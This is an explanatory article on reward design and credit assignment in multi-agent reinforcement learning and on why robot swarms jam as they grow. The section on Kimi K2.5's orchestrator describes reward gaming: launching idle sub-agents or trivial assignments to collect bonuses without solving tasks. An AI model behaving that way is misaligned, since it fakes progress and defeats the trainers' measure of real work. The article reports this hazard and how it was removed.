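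Suppose the better of an agent's two actions adds 1 point more to the team's score than the other, and each teammate's experimenting independently moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of 1. Independent variances add, so in a team of N agents the teammates contribute a total variance of N − 1. The agent then has to try each action 16 times in a team of three, and about 2,400 times in a team of 300, to measure the gap between the actions with a standard error of half a point. Rewarding each agent with the team's average instead of its total doesn't reduce the number of trials, because dividing by N shrinks the noise and the agent's own effect equally.

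Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of this. They compared learning from the value of everyone's joint action with learning from the value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others might do. The joint version has extra variance of at most

(N − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²).

Here ε is the most one agent's choice can change the expected score, B limits how sharply the policy responds to an adjustment, and γ is the weight given to later rewards relative to immediate ones. These three need not change as agents join, and if they don't, the limit grows in proportion to N.

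An upper limit doesn't prove that the variance gets that large. Yang and Liu measured it in a simple congestion game where they could calculate the exact gradient for comparison. The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than in proportion to N.

Better algorithms can't fully solve the problem if they learn only from the team's score. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any such algorithm needs a number of trials that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, N. For large systems in which agents also receive local rewards, they found methods that need a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies N by 100 but its logarithm by only 3.

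### Learning each agent's contribution

Difference rewards require a way to calculate what the team would have scored without the agent. When there is no formula or simulator for this, researchers have had the learning algorithm estimate it. COMA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, trains a network called a critic to predict the team's result from everyone's actions. It then compares the prediction for the action the agent took with the average prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed. This average is called a counterfactual baseline.

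Kuba and colleagues proved that with a perfectly accurate critic, the limit on COMA's extra variance does not depend on N. Yang and Liu's claim that noise from other agents still grows with N in methods of this kind is therefore too broad in theory. In practice, the critic has to learn from the same noisy scores, and Kuba and colleagues note that COMA still has high variance in experiments.

Value decomposition, another approach from the same period, learns a separate value for each agent's action and combines these values into a prediction for the team. VDN adds them up, while QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Both handle crowded resources badly, because whether one more robot at the loading dock helps or hurts depends on how many others choose the dock at the same moment.

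### Guiding agents with an engineer's model

Yang and Liu trained up to 1,500 agents with descent-guided policy gradient, which avoids the noise by adding information from outside the team's score. The method works in five steps.

1. Describe the whole system by a list of quantities x, such as the load on each server or the output of each power station.
2. Use a standard engineering model to calculate what these quantities would be if the system ran efficiently. This is the reference state, r. The real system need not be able to reach it.
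3. Measure how far the system is from the reference by d = ½‖x − r‖², which is half the sum of the squared gaps.
4. Work out how each agent's action changes d. This is the product (x − r)·z, where z lists the effect of the action on each quantity.
5. Mix the resulting gradient with the ordinary one, using a weight α between 0 and 1: (1 − α) × the gradient of the team's score − α × the gradient of the expected distance.

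Suppose a dispatcher's job raises a server's load by 5 percentage points, to 80%, when the reference is 60%. The gap from the reference times the change in load is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The positive sign means the action moved the system away from the reference, so training makes that action less likely. If the server had ended up at 40%, the product would have been −0.01 and training would have made the action more likely. The calculation includes only the server that received the job, so what hundreds of other dispatchers did elsewhere doesn't affect it. In the congestion game, the variance of this added term levelled off at about 2 with 100 or more agents.

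Yang and Liu prove that the variance of the mixture can stay below a fixed limit, O(1), however large N becomes. This holds for the best choice of α, which approaches 1 as N grows, so agents in larger teams have to learn more from the model and less from the team's score. In their tests with 100 or more agents, Yang and Liu fixed α at 0.9. The ordinary gradient then still contributes 1% of its variance, which in the congestion game at N = 1,500 would be about 57 and would keep rising with N. The method therefore gives the team's score less weight rather than extracting a clearer signal from it.

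The proofs need three assumptions.

- The reference state must not depend on what the agents have learned.
- Moving the system towards the reference must always improve the expected team score. Given this and the previous assumption, and flexible enough policies, the added term doesn't change the points at which learning comes to rest.
- Each quantity may change by only a limited amount per step, regardless of N. This rules out the worst kind of congestion. If 1,500 dispatchers all sent a job to the same server at once, its load would jump by an amount proportional to N.

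In the main tests, dispatchers placed jobs on servers. There were as many servers as dispatchers, so adding dispatchers didn't make the system more crowded. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. With two dispatchers, the new method did about as well as the standard algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO. With five, it scored −11.0, while MAPPO and IPPO scored −21.6 and −23.0. With ten, it scored −9.7, while they scored −29.4 and −28.7 despite training for two and a half times as many episodes. With more than ten, MAPPO and IPPO failed to converge.

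In separate tests, the researchers compared the trained agents with a central dispatcher that could see every server. The dispatcher did better with ten agents (−12.2 against −13.2), but the trained agents were slightly ahead from 200 agents upwards, scoring −10.4 against −10.7 at 1,500. The model was needed only for training, which took about 35 minutes on a laptop at the largest size. These comparisons didn't include difference rewards, so they don't show which of the two approaches would do better on a task where both are possible.

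### When individual rewards are enough

Where agents seldom interfere with each other, a much simpler approach can work. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (accepted December 2024), Li and Li simulated drones that divide up jobs such as inspecting wind turbines. They ran 10, 15, 20 and 26 drones with as many jobs as drones, and enlarged the map so that about 40% of its points always held a job.

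On the smallest map, with up to ten drones, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates, though drones with individual rewards usually finished sooner. On the larger maps, the success rate stayed close to 100% under individual rewards but dropped steeply under the shared reward, with missions lasting almost to the 600-step limit. Longer flights make the larger maps harder under both rewards.

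The simulation left out most of the ways drones could harm each other. Li and Li assumed that drones avoid collisions automatically, and let several work on one job without hindering each other. The drones moved one after another within each time step, and the individual reward gave each drone credit for how much its move reduced the team's remaining work. This is close to a difference reward, because it compares the work left after the drone's move with the work that would have been left had it done nothing. The result is therefore better evidence for giving agents clear credit for helping the team than for rewarding them for pursuing their own interests.

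An individual reward is safe when an agent's actions affect nobody else. The harm term in the difference reward is then zero, so the agent's own payoff equals its difference reward and is both factored and easy to learn from. On a congested resource, the harm grows with the number of users. At the loading dock, it rises from 0 to 6 points as the number of robots there goes from one to four. Once the harm exceeds a robot's own payoff, an individual reward favours an action that lowers the team's score. Individual rewards also fail when an agent mainly helps others, as in the number-sharing teams of language models.

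Between these extremes, an agent's reward can include only the teammates it can affect. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, count a teammate's reward from the moment the agent's action could have influenced it. In a foraging game, one standard algorithm scored 0.89 with this method, compared with 0.66 under individual rewards and 0.68 under a shared one. In another task, where the researchers knew which agents affected which, the method's lead over the shared reward widened as agents joined. It did not improve results in a combat game where the algorithm had to learn these links. If every agent immediately affects every other, the method becomes the ordinary shared reward, so it helps least with a resource that everyone uses at once.

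Credit is harder to assign in teams of language models, where there is usually no formula for what the team would have achieved without one member's message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of agent teams built on Kimi K2.5, which can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps on a task. If every agent gets equal credit for the result, a decisive message earns no more than routine chatter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes credit assignment among such agents as "in its infancy". Methods that leave out one agent at a time need a separate evaluation for each, so a team of 300 needs 300 evaluations, whereas an agent in the bar problem needed only a head count.

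## Why do collision penalties and teamwork bonuses stop working in a crowd?

A difference reward penalizes each agent for the harm it does in the current situation, so the penalty grows with the number of others affected. Designers often use a simpler method, subtracting a fixed number of points for each collision or adding a fixed bonus for working together, and adjust the number until a trial goes well. A number chosen this way suits the density of agents in the trial but can be badly wrong at other densities.

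### A penalty tuned for one density

Suppose round robots half a metre across earn 1 point per metre driven and lose 5 points each time they touch another robot. A driving robot touches any other whose centre comes within half a metre of its own, so it sweeps a path 1 metre wide. If n other robots stand at random places in an arena of 100 square metres, the driving robot touches an average of n/100 of them per metre and earns an average of 1 − 5n/100 points per metre.

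| Other robots | Encounters per 100 metres | Value of a metre, penalty 5 | Value of a metre, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30 | −0.50 | 0.40 |

With 20 others, driving earns nothing. With 30, it loses half a point per metre, so the best policy is to stand still, and a good learning algorithm will find it. The break-even point is a density of one robot per 5 square metres, which equals 1 / (penalty × path width). In an arena of 600 square metres, driving among 30 others would again earn 0.75 points per metre.

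A designer who began with the crowded arena would make the opposite mistake. Cutting the penalty to 2 gets the robots moving among 30 others, but in the sparse arena a robot usually has room to go round another one. If the detour loses it 3 points of progress, a penalty of 5 is enough to make it go round, but with a penalty of 2 it scores higher by driving on and hitting the other robot. With five others around, this happens about once every 20 metres, and nearly all of these collisions are avoidable.

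The table leaves out steering and assumes that the other robots stand still. If they all drive at the same speed in random directions, encounters per metre rise by about 27%, and driving yields no net reward once there are 16 others. But moving robots also hit parked ones. If a parked robot is penalized for those encounters too, then with 30 others, parking is the better choice only once more than about half of them have parked. A fleet of that size could therefore keep moving if it was already moving, but would stay halted once it had stopped.

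The reason for setting the penalty at 5 also matters. If an encounter really does 5 points' worth of damage, robots that refuse to move among 30 others are behaving correctly, and the owner should take some of them off the floor. If the designer picked 5 because it produced sensible driving in a small trial, the number is no guide to how robots should behave among 30.

### The freezing robot problem

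Robots that share space with people had this problem before anyone trained them with rewards. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though there is usually a way through.

Many planners predict each person's path separately, as a region of possible positions that widens the further ahead they look. In a dense crowd, these regions cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction, which several research groups have worked on, can't be enough to solve this. Suppose a row of people approaches shoulder to shoulder, and the robot knows exactly where each of them will walk. It has to go all the way round the row, although the people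 would have let it pass. In one cafeteria test, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make room for it hit the wall while trying to get out of the way.

Trautman's alternative was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, so that the predicted paths bend around one another as people's paths do. The test consisted of 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best version of this cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's path separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third kind of planner, which is widely used and reacts only to what is nearby, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

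The planners that froze were applying a safety standard to each path, not a badly weighted penalty, so replacing a penalty with a strict rule does not by itself remove the dependence on crowd density. The cooperative planner depends on others giving way, which people in a cafeteria mostly do. Robots can too if their designers program all of them to, and Trautman cites earlier work in which such robots avoided collisions and moved much more efficiently.

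Later methods change the reward to keep the robot moving. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow so that it joins a group of people going its way, and the reward includes credit for following the crowd. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) scales the reward for keeping a comfortable distance from people with the density around the robot, so that this term doesn't outweigh the rest of the reward when many people are close. The robot also observes a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and a few summary statistics about the crowd, which keeps its inputs similar at any density. In crowds denser than those it had trained in, the robot mostly avoided collisions and rarely froze.

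### Training with eight and running with hundreds

*Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when agents that learned to avoid each other in a small group join a large one. The researchers trained eight simulated drones to fly in formation in a room 10 metres long, wide and high. Each drone could see six neighbours. They then ran the same policy with up to 128 drones, first unchanged and then after extra training at the new size, which took about four hours, a fifth of the original training time.

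| Drones | Collisions per drone per minute | After extra training | Metres from target | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 | 4.32 | 3.05 |

Without extra training, each of 128 drones had a collision about every seven seconds. They had never flown in a crowd like this, and a poorly chosen penalty can't explain most of the collisions. The penalty was 5 points per collision, apparently at every swarm size, yet extra training cut collisions at 128 drones by 84% and brought the drones closer to their targets. Even with that training, each drone still had a collision about every 44 seconds. Batra and colleagues attribute much of this to chain reactions, in which one collision knocks drones into others.

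A second penalty in the same reward does grow with crowding. A drone loses points for every visible neighbour within a warning distance of twice its frame size, and the losses add up. Under the published weights, the penalty per second for one neighbour at half that distance is the same as for being 5 metres off target. With six such neighbours, the drone loses as many points as it would for being 30 metres off target, which is farther than the room allows. This may be one reason drones in larger swarms stayed farther from their targets, though larger swarms also take up more space.

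Control barrier functions constrain the agent's actions instead of penalizing collisions. A barrier function gives each situation a number h, which is positive as long as the agent can still avoid a collision. The controller may let h fall no faster than α × h, so h must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and it never becomes negative. Within that limit, the agent stays as close as it can to the course it would have taken alone. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller of this type with eight agents and used it with up to 1,024.

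*GCBF+* (2024) repeated this with an improved method and both kinds of enlargement. In one set of tests, the area stayed fixed while the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024. More than 80% of the agents still avoided every collision, the best result of any method tested, but fewer and fewer reached their goals because they blocked one another. In another set, the area grew as well, and over 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals safely, even with 128 obstacles. For one type of simulated vehicle, 1,024 agents meant 32 times the training density in the first set but only twice the training density in the second. The controller therefore coped well enough with more agents but had trouble with higher density.

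The paper also tested InforMARL, a method that learns from a reward with a collision penalty, and it failed in the opposite way. Nearly all its agents reached their goals at every density, but many more of them collided. It worked well only with a penalty weight between about 1 and 10. Below that range the agents were reckless, and above it they often failed to arrive. That test varied the weight but not the density, so it doesn't show whether the good range shifts in a crowd, as the worked example suggests it should. The barrier method's own setting, α, worked anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and values outside that range produced the same two errors. *GCBF+* attributes the blocking partly to a lack of cooperation between the agents, which is close to Trautman's diagnosis of robots among people.

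### Raising the number in stages

If practice at the new size helps, a designer can build it into training from the start. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a few agents until they stop improving. It then copies each one to double the population, trains again, and repeats until it reaches the required number. This works only if the agents' networks can accept any number of neighbours.

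*Decentralized Coverage Path Planning with Reinforcement Learning and Dual Guidance* (2022) starts with three robots that divide up an area to cover, and adds one more each time the team reaches a set standard. Picking the number of robots at random in each round makes learning slow and unstable, because teams of different sizes score differently and it becomes hard to tell whether a low score reflects bad choices or a large team.

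Staged training addresses the learning failure but doesn't change the reward. In the arena with 30 other robots and a penalty of 5, better training would only make the robots more likely to stand still. The designer also has to know roughly how many agents the system will have, and pay for training with that many.

### A price that adjusts itself

Another approach is to set a fixed limit on harm and let the penalty vary. The penalty rises when the agents exceed the limit and falls, to zero if necessary, when they stay well below it. Mathematicians call this kind of penalty a Lagrange multiplier.

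Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, used it for buildings that draw electricity from one grid. Each building has a battery and solar power and tries to keep its bill down. Together they must keep their average draw below a limit c, set in the main tests at 27% of peak demand. Each building also has to meet all its own demand eventually, though it may postpone some. The reward subtracts a price λ for every unit drawn from the grid, and after each step the building updates the price:

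new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (the building's draw − c/N), but never below zero.

With seven buildings, the limit was about 47 kilowatt-hours per step, so each building's share, c/N, was 6.7. A building that draws 8.7 raises its price by 0.02, then moves it a little towards the average of its neighbours' prices. Training used prices from 0 to 15 and gave each building the current price as an input, so the buildings had already learned how to respond when it changed.

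The averaging was essential. Two of the seven buildings needed twice as much power as the others, so an equal share wasn't enough for them. When the buildings didn't exchange prices, the prices at those two rose to the maximum of 15. Total use stayed under the limit, but only because buildings kept postponing demand, and the backlog grew without end. As with a frozen robot, nothing unsafe happened, but the work didn't get done. With averaging, the prices converged, total use stayed under the limit and the backlog stopped growing. Costs were within 0.1% of those under a central controller with access to every building's usage data.

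Fixed penalties did much worse. Of 414 policies, each trained with a different pair of fixed weights for grid use and unmet demand, only seven kept to the limit without a growing backlog, and all seven had a grid penalty of at least 6. The adjustable price settled at about 1.5, so a designer who fixed the penalty there would probably have failed. One explanation is that a moving price lets a building alternate between drawing heavily and holding back, so its average use can meet a limit that no single price would meet.

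Amaya-Corredor and colleagues then ran the system with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings, using the same two trained policies, one for each type of building. Running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the prices converged at every size. The paper does not report costs, unmet demand or compliance with the limit at 1,000 buildings, so the evidence that the system performed well comes from much smaller groups.

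The limit was a percentage of peak demand. If that percentage didn't change, the limit grew with the number of buildings and each building's share stayed about the same, as if the arena had been enlarged along with the fleet. With a fixed supply, each building's share, c/N, would shrink as buildings joined, and at some point no price would help. Even the small group couldn't meet a limit of 20% of peak demand.

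One building's choices also never changed another's battery or demand. The method's guarantees require this independence, and the paper explicitly excludes traffic and robots moving through a shared space. The limit is on a long-run average, which suits a grid that can tolerate an hour of high demand followed by an hour of low demand, but a drone can't make up for a crash by flying carefully afterwards. The self-adjusting price is a promising idea for collisions, but this study did not test it on them.

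### Bonuses for working in parallel

Rewards for teamwork have the same weakness in reverse. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its language model Kimi K2.5 to split a task among copies of a model working at the same time. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and launches sub-agents to do the parts, up to a maximum of 100 according to Kimi's announcement of the model.

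As the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, explain, only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents' weights stay fixed, which avoids having to assign credit among them. The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × parallel bonus + λ₂ × finish bonus + task score.

The task score measures whether the answer is right and how good it is. The parallel bonus rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents. Without it, training tended towards "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that is still bad at dividing up work gains little by trying, so it may never try often enough to improve.

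Rewarding an orchestrator for each sub-agent it launches lets it score well without solving the task. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and each sub-agent earns 0.05 (invented figures). An orchestrator that solves the task with three useful sub-agents gets 1.15, while one that launches a hundred idle sub-agents and solves nothing gets 5. The Kimi Team call this behaviour "spurious parallelism". The bonus is small next to the task score with three sub-agents but outweighs it with a hundred, just as the collision penalty outweighed the reward for driving.

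The finish bonus rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments, so an orchestrator can't profit by launching sub-agents that never finish anything. But it can still collect the bonus by handing out a hundred trivial assignments that are sure to be completed. So Moonshot gradually reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, and by the end only the task score counted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the same reason for removing them, that the orchestrator could otherwise collect bonuses by launching too many sub-agents or padding out the work. However, the survey describes the parallel bonus as a reward for actual speedup, which would be much harder to game than the reward for launching sub-agents that Moonshot describes.

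A bonus for parallel work can be faded out once the orchestrator has learned when parallel work helps, because parallel work is only a means to an end. A collision penalty usually has to stay, because collisions do harm even after the robots have finished learning.

Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could take, in a way that favours useful division of labour. It measures length in "critical steps", which for each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Adding fifty sub-agents with five steps each leaves the count at 41, whereas splitting the 40-step job into two equal halves reduces it to 21. Pointless sub-agents therefore leave the count unchanged but add to the computing bill. The measure also leaves out congestion. If a hundred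 sub-agents query the same slow website, each may wait much longer while taking the same number of steps.

The Kimi Team report that parallel work increased along with accuracy during training. In broad web searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 79.0% for finding the right items, compared with the single agent's 72.8%. These comparisons don't show how an orchestrator trained without the bonuses would have done, and according to the survey, Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

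An outside test suggests that models that readily run sub-agents in parallel don't necessarily do it well. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many sub-agents each model kept running at once, and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Moonshot's training bonus may have left Kimi K2.5 with a habit of launching too many sub-agents, but Qwen3.5, from another company, also ran far more than most models, so it's unclear whether the bonus caused the habit.

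## What happens when robot swarms are enlarged?

A robot swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that each act on what they sense nearby, with no central controller. When researchers add robots to a floor of fixed size, total output usually rises up to a certain number of robots, called the critical size, and then falls. Designers often expect no such limit, since no robot has to keep track of all the others. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but several groups have also seen crowding undo the benefit of extra robots in experiments with physical robots.

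### Time lost to avoidance

Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled robots that collect pucks scattered over an arena and carry them to a home area at its edge. When two robots come within sensing distance, each stops, turns by a random angle and drives on. A robot is therefore always searching, carrying a puck home or avoiding another robot. The model follows the average number of robots in each state by adding those that enter it and subtracting those that leave. For the carrying robots, this gives

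change per second = pucks found − robots that stop to avoid others + robots that finish avoiding − pucks delivered.

The terms work as follows.

- Pucks found per second equal 0.015 × the number of searching robots × the number of pucks still on the floor.
- A searching robot meets each other robot about 0.04 times per second. A carrying robot does so about 0.08 times, because crowding is worst near home.
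- Each avoidance manoeuvre takes τ seconds, starting at 3.
- Pucks delivered per second equal the number of carrying robots divided by the time the trip home takes. That time is 16 seconds without interference and 16 × (1 + 0.08 × τ × N) seconds in a group of N. With τ at 3, this comes to 35 seconds for five robots and 54 for ten.

Lerman and colleagues compared the model with simulations of one to ten robots and twenty pucks, and the two agreed well. The time needed to clear the arena fell to a minimum as the group grew, then rose. Each robot's efficiency fell with every robot added, even while the group was still getting faster.

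In the simulations, avoidance also took longer in larger groups because a robot turning away from one neighbour often ran into another. The model therefore lets τ rise steadily with N. To see how much this matters, suppose pucks are so plentiful that searching takes no time, and count only the N − 1 other robots that a robot can meet. If every encounter takes 3 seconds, the group delivers 3.75 × N / (1 + 0.24 × (N − 1)) pucks per minute. In the last column, each added robot lengthens every encounter by 0.3 seconds (an invented figure).

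| Robots | Pucks per minute, encounters always 3 seconds | Pucks per minute, encounters lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 14.5 | 3.2 |

When encounters between robots have a fixed length, output levels off below 15.6 pucks a minute, so extra robots add little but don't reduce output. When encounters lengthen, output peaks at six robots, and forty robots together deliver fewer pucks than one robot alone.

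The arena's layout can move or remove the peak. Lerman and colleagues describe work by Sugawara and coworkers, who put the home area in the centre of the arena. The time to finish fell in proportion to the number of robots, as long as the robots did not signal to each other, and experiments with physical robots confirmed this. Lerman and colleagues think the difference arose because a central home was less crowded than one at the edge.

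### The Universal Scalability Law

The last column of the table follows a formula that engineers use for parallel computers, the Universal Scalability Law. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, apply it to swarms:

C(n) = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + bn(n − 1)).

C(n) is the output of n robots relative to the output of one. The parameter a measures contention, the loss from competing for something shared, such as a doorway, and b measures what the law calls a lack of coherence, the extra effort of staying coordinated. Because b is multiplied by n(n − 1), twice the number of pairs of robots, this loss grows much faster than the group. As robots are added, output levels off at 1/a times that of one robot if b is zero, but eventually falls if b is positive. The puck collectors with lengthening encounters have a = 0.216 and b = 0.024.

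To find the peak, divide the top and bottom of the formula by n:

C(n) = 1 / ((1 − a)/n + (a − b) + bn).

Output is highest where the denominator is lowest. The middle term doesn't change with n. The other two always multiply to the same number, (1 − a)b, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting (1 − a)/n equal to bn gives

n = √((1 − a)/b),

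which is 5.7 for the puck collectors.

Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues fitted the law to simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Each robot drove around sampling tiles, and the group then decided by majority vote. In one version, the robots had no bodies and passed through each other, and their accuracy kept improving as the group grew. In the other, they had to turn to avoid each other and collected no new samples while turning. Accuracy rose until there were about 10 to 15 robots, then slowly declined.

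On the hardest floor, where 51% of the tiles were one colour, the fit gave a = 0.7971 and b = 0.0012, which puts the peak at √(0.2029/0.0012), or 13 robots. On the easiest floor, with 55% of one colour, the fitted peak was near 29 robots. So the critical size depended on how hard the question was, even though the robots and the size of the floor were the same.

These peaks are very flat. On the hardest floor, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 62.8% with 13 robots and 62.0% with 29, a difference smaller than the curve's typical error of about 3 percentage points. Extending the curve to 500 robots gives 37%, worse than guessing, but the paper calls such extrapolations pessimistic. The high value of *a* probably doesn't mean that robots spent most of their time obstructing each other, because extra votes bring diminishing returns even without crowding, and the fit can attribute that loss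 to *a*.

Other hump-shaped formulas also fit swarm data. Hamann (2013), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, multiplied a cooperation term, Nᵇ, by an interference term that shrinks exponentially, e^(cN) with c negative. The resulting curve peaks at N = b/(−c), and Hamann fitted it to earlier foraging results by Lerman and Galstyan. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence of what causes the decline.

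### Sudden collapse

Both formulas describe a gradual decline. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) found a more abrupt decline in three simulated tasks.

The largest simulated system was a warehouse for online fashion orders, based on one that the company EMHS was developing. Robots hang from a grid of rails, and each carries a bag. When two need the same stretch of rail, the one with lower priority waits. The researchers varied how many robots per hour set out for the packing station, and ran the simulation 96 times at each rate. At low rates, throughput rose in proportion to the rate. At about 10,000 robots an hour, the robots jammed in a few runs and throughput fell close to zero, while the other runs continued at full capacity. As the rate rose further, more runs jammed, until all of them did.

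In the second task, robots circled scattered pucks and nudged them inwards to a goal. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each group size from one to twenty robots. Groups of about six did best. With ten or more robots, the results split into successes and failures. With 16, for example, some trials ended with every puck at the goal and others with the robots jammed.

The third task, which came from Hamann's earlier paper, was to move towards a light that the robots could detect but not locate. Robots that saw the light kept a larger distance from their neighbours than robots in shadow, so those in shadow pushed the others forward and the group drifted towards the light. Larger groups moved faster, up to about 15 robots. At that size, some groups began to barely advance because the robots triggered each other's avoidance moves too often. Hamann's simulation contained no randomness once a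 run had begun, so the starting positions alone determined whether a group moved or got stuck.

An average hides this split. Suppose 90 of 96 warehouse runs deliver 10,000 bags and six deliver none. The average is 9,375, which looks like a mild loss of efficiency, though no run delivered that number. Hamann warns that a curve of such averages can describe behaviour that never occurs, and suggests reading it as a success rate. An operator may well add more robots after seeing 94% of full output, but probably won't after seeing a 6% chance of a standstill.

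Tuning for the highest output also brings the system closer to these failures. In the warehouse, throughput kept rising with the arrival rate up to the point where the first runs jammed, so an engineer who raises the rate as long as throughput improves will stop very close to a jam.

Kuckling and colleagues offer a model of why this happens, in which each robot is working alone, sharing space with others or obstructing them. Robots switch between these states when they meet. For some settings, the same number of robots can settle into either of two stable conditions. With 40 robots, for example, most may work alone or most may obstruct each other, depending on how they start.

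In the model, removing the robot that triggered a jam may not clear it, because work resumes only when the number of robots falls to a second, lower threshold. A swarm near its critical size can also take a very long time to settle. Such a swarm, which Kuckling and colleagues describe as running on "borrowed time", may perform well throughout a trial and collapse later.

The numbers in this model are illustrative, not measured in a real swarm. All three sets of results also come from simulations, and the paper leaves open whether the split matters in working industrial systems.

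### Jams among physical robots

In *Single file motion of robot swarms*, Alonso-Llanes, Garcimartín and Zuriguel (2024) tested up to 30 robots, each 11 centimetres across, as they followed a circular line 2 metres in diameter. A robot stopped whenever it detected another within 15 centimetres ahead and set off again when the way was clear.

The flow of robots around the ring grew in proportion to their number until there were between 15 and 18, and then fell. Beyond that point, waves of stopping and starting travelled backwards through the line, as they do on motorways. With 24 or 30 robots, jams no longer had a typical duration, and the average jam became longer the longer the researchers measured. This is plausible because the ring is 628 centimetres long and each robot plus its stopping distance takes up 26 centimetres, so only 24 robots can move freely at once. Raising the robots' speed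 from 28 to 69 centimetres a second did not change the number at which flow began to fall.

In *Collective clog control*, by Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues, physical robots dug magnetic pellets out of the end of a tunnel and carried them back. The tunnel was three robot widths across, but the robots were oblong and had trouble turning round in it. Under the simplest rule, a robot that had dropped its load went straight back to dig. Output rose with the number of robots until the tunnel became crowded. With four robots, two that got in each other's way often failed to separate before a third arrived, and all four could then jam and block the tunnel.

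"Dig as much as you can" thus worked well as an instruction for a few robots but badly for four. Aguilar and colleagues tried two alternatives. One gave the robots unequal chances of entering the tunnel, so that some did most of the work. Under the other, a robot turned back if it hadn't reached the digging site within a set time. Both beat the original rule with four robots. Unequal chances made jams rarer, and turning back made them shorter.

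The researchers took these ideas from fire ants. In groups of about 30, between 22% and 31% of the ants never entered the tunnel during two days of digging, and others often turned back without a load when the way was blocked. Simulated ants that always worked achieved the best flow at only a few colony sizes. When the researchers optimized the division of labour for each size, it became more unequal as the colony grew, which kept the number of ants in the tunnel close to ideal.

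The physical robots also jammed sooner than theory predicted. In a simple model, traffic flowed best with one digger for each body width of tunnel, or about three diggers, but the robots did best with an average of less than one in the tunnel. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the robots' poor manoeuvring in tight spaces, so a simulation that leaves out such difficulties may overestimate the critical size.

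Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, let similar physical robots find their own division of labour. All the robots started with the same chance of entering the tunnel. Each raised its chance after a successful trip and lowered it after a failed one, so some came to dig often while others mostly rested. In early tests, this worked better than a fixed chance of turning back when the tunnel was about ten robot lengths long, but not when it was shorter than four. The researchers therefore had each robot estimate the tunnel's length and make smaller adjustments in short tunnels than in long ones. The final version dug more than the fixed rules. It did not need a count of the robots, but the researchers had to work out how the rule should change with tunnel length.

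Some rules fail when there are too few robots. Lerman and colleagues describe experiments by Ijspeert and others in which two to six physical robots pulled four sticks out of holes. Each stick needed two robots, so the first to arrive held it and waited for help. With more robots than sticks, it was best to wait indefinitely, because a free robot would always come along. With fewer robots than sticks, waiting indefinitely stopped all work because every robot eventually held a stick of its own, so a waiting time chosen with six robots could be useless with three.

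### Learning to share a tunnel

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* simulated the tunnel task on a grid, with agents that learned their behaviour from rewards. The table shows how many pellets the agents delivered per episode.

| Agents | MAPPO | Independent learners | Learners with fading traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| 2 | 99 | 63 | 87 |
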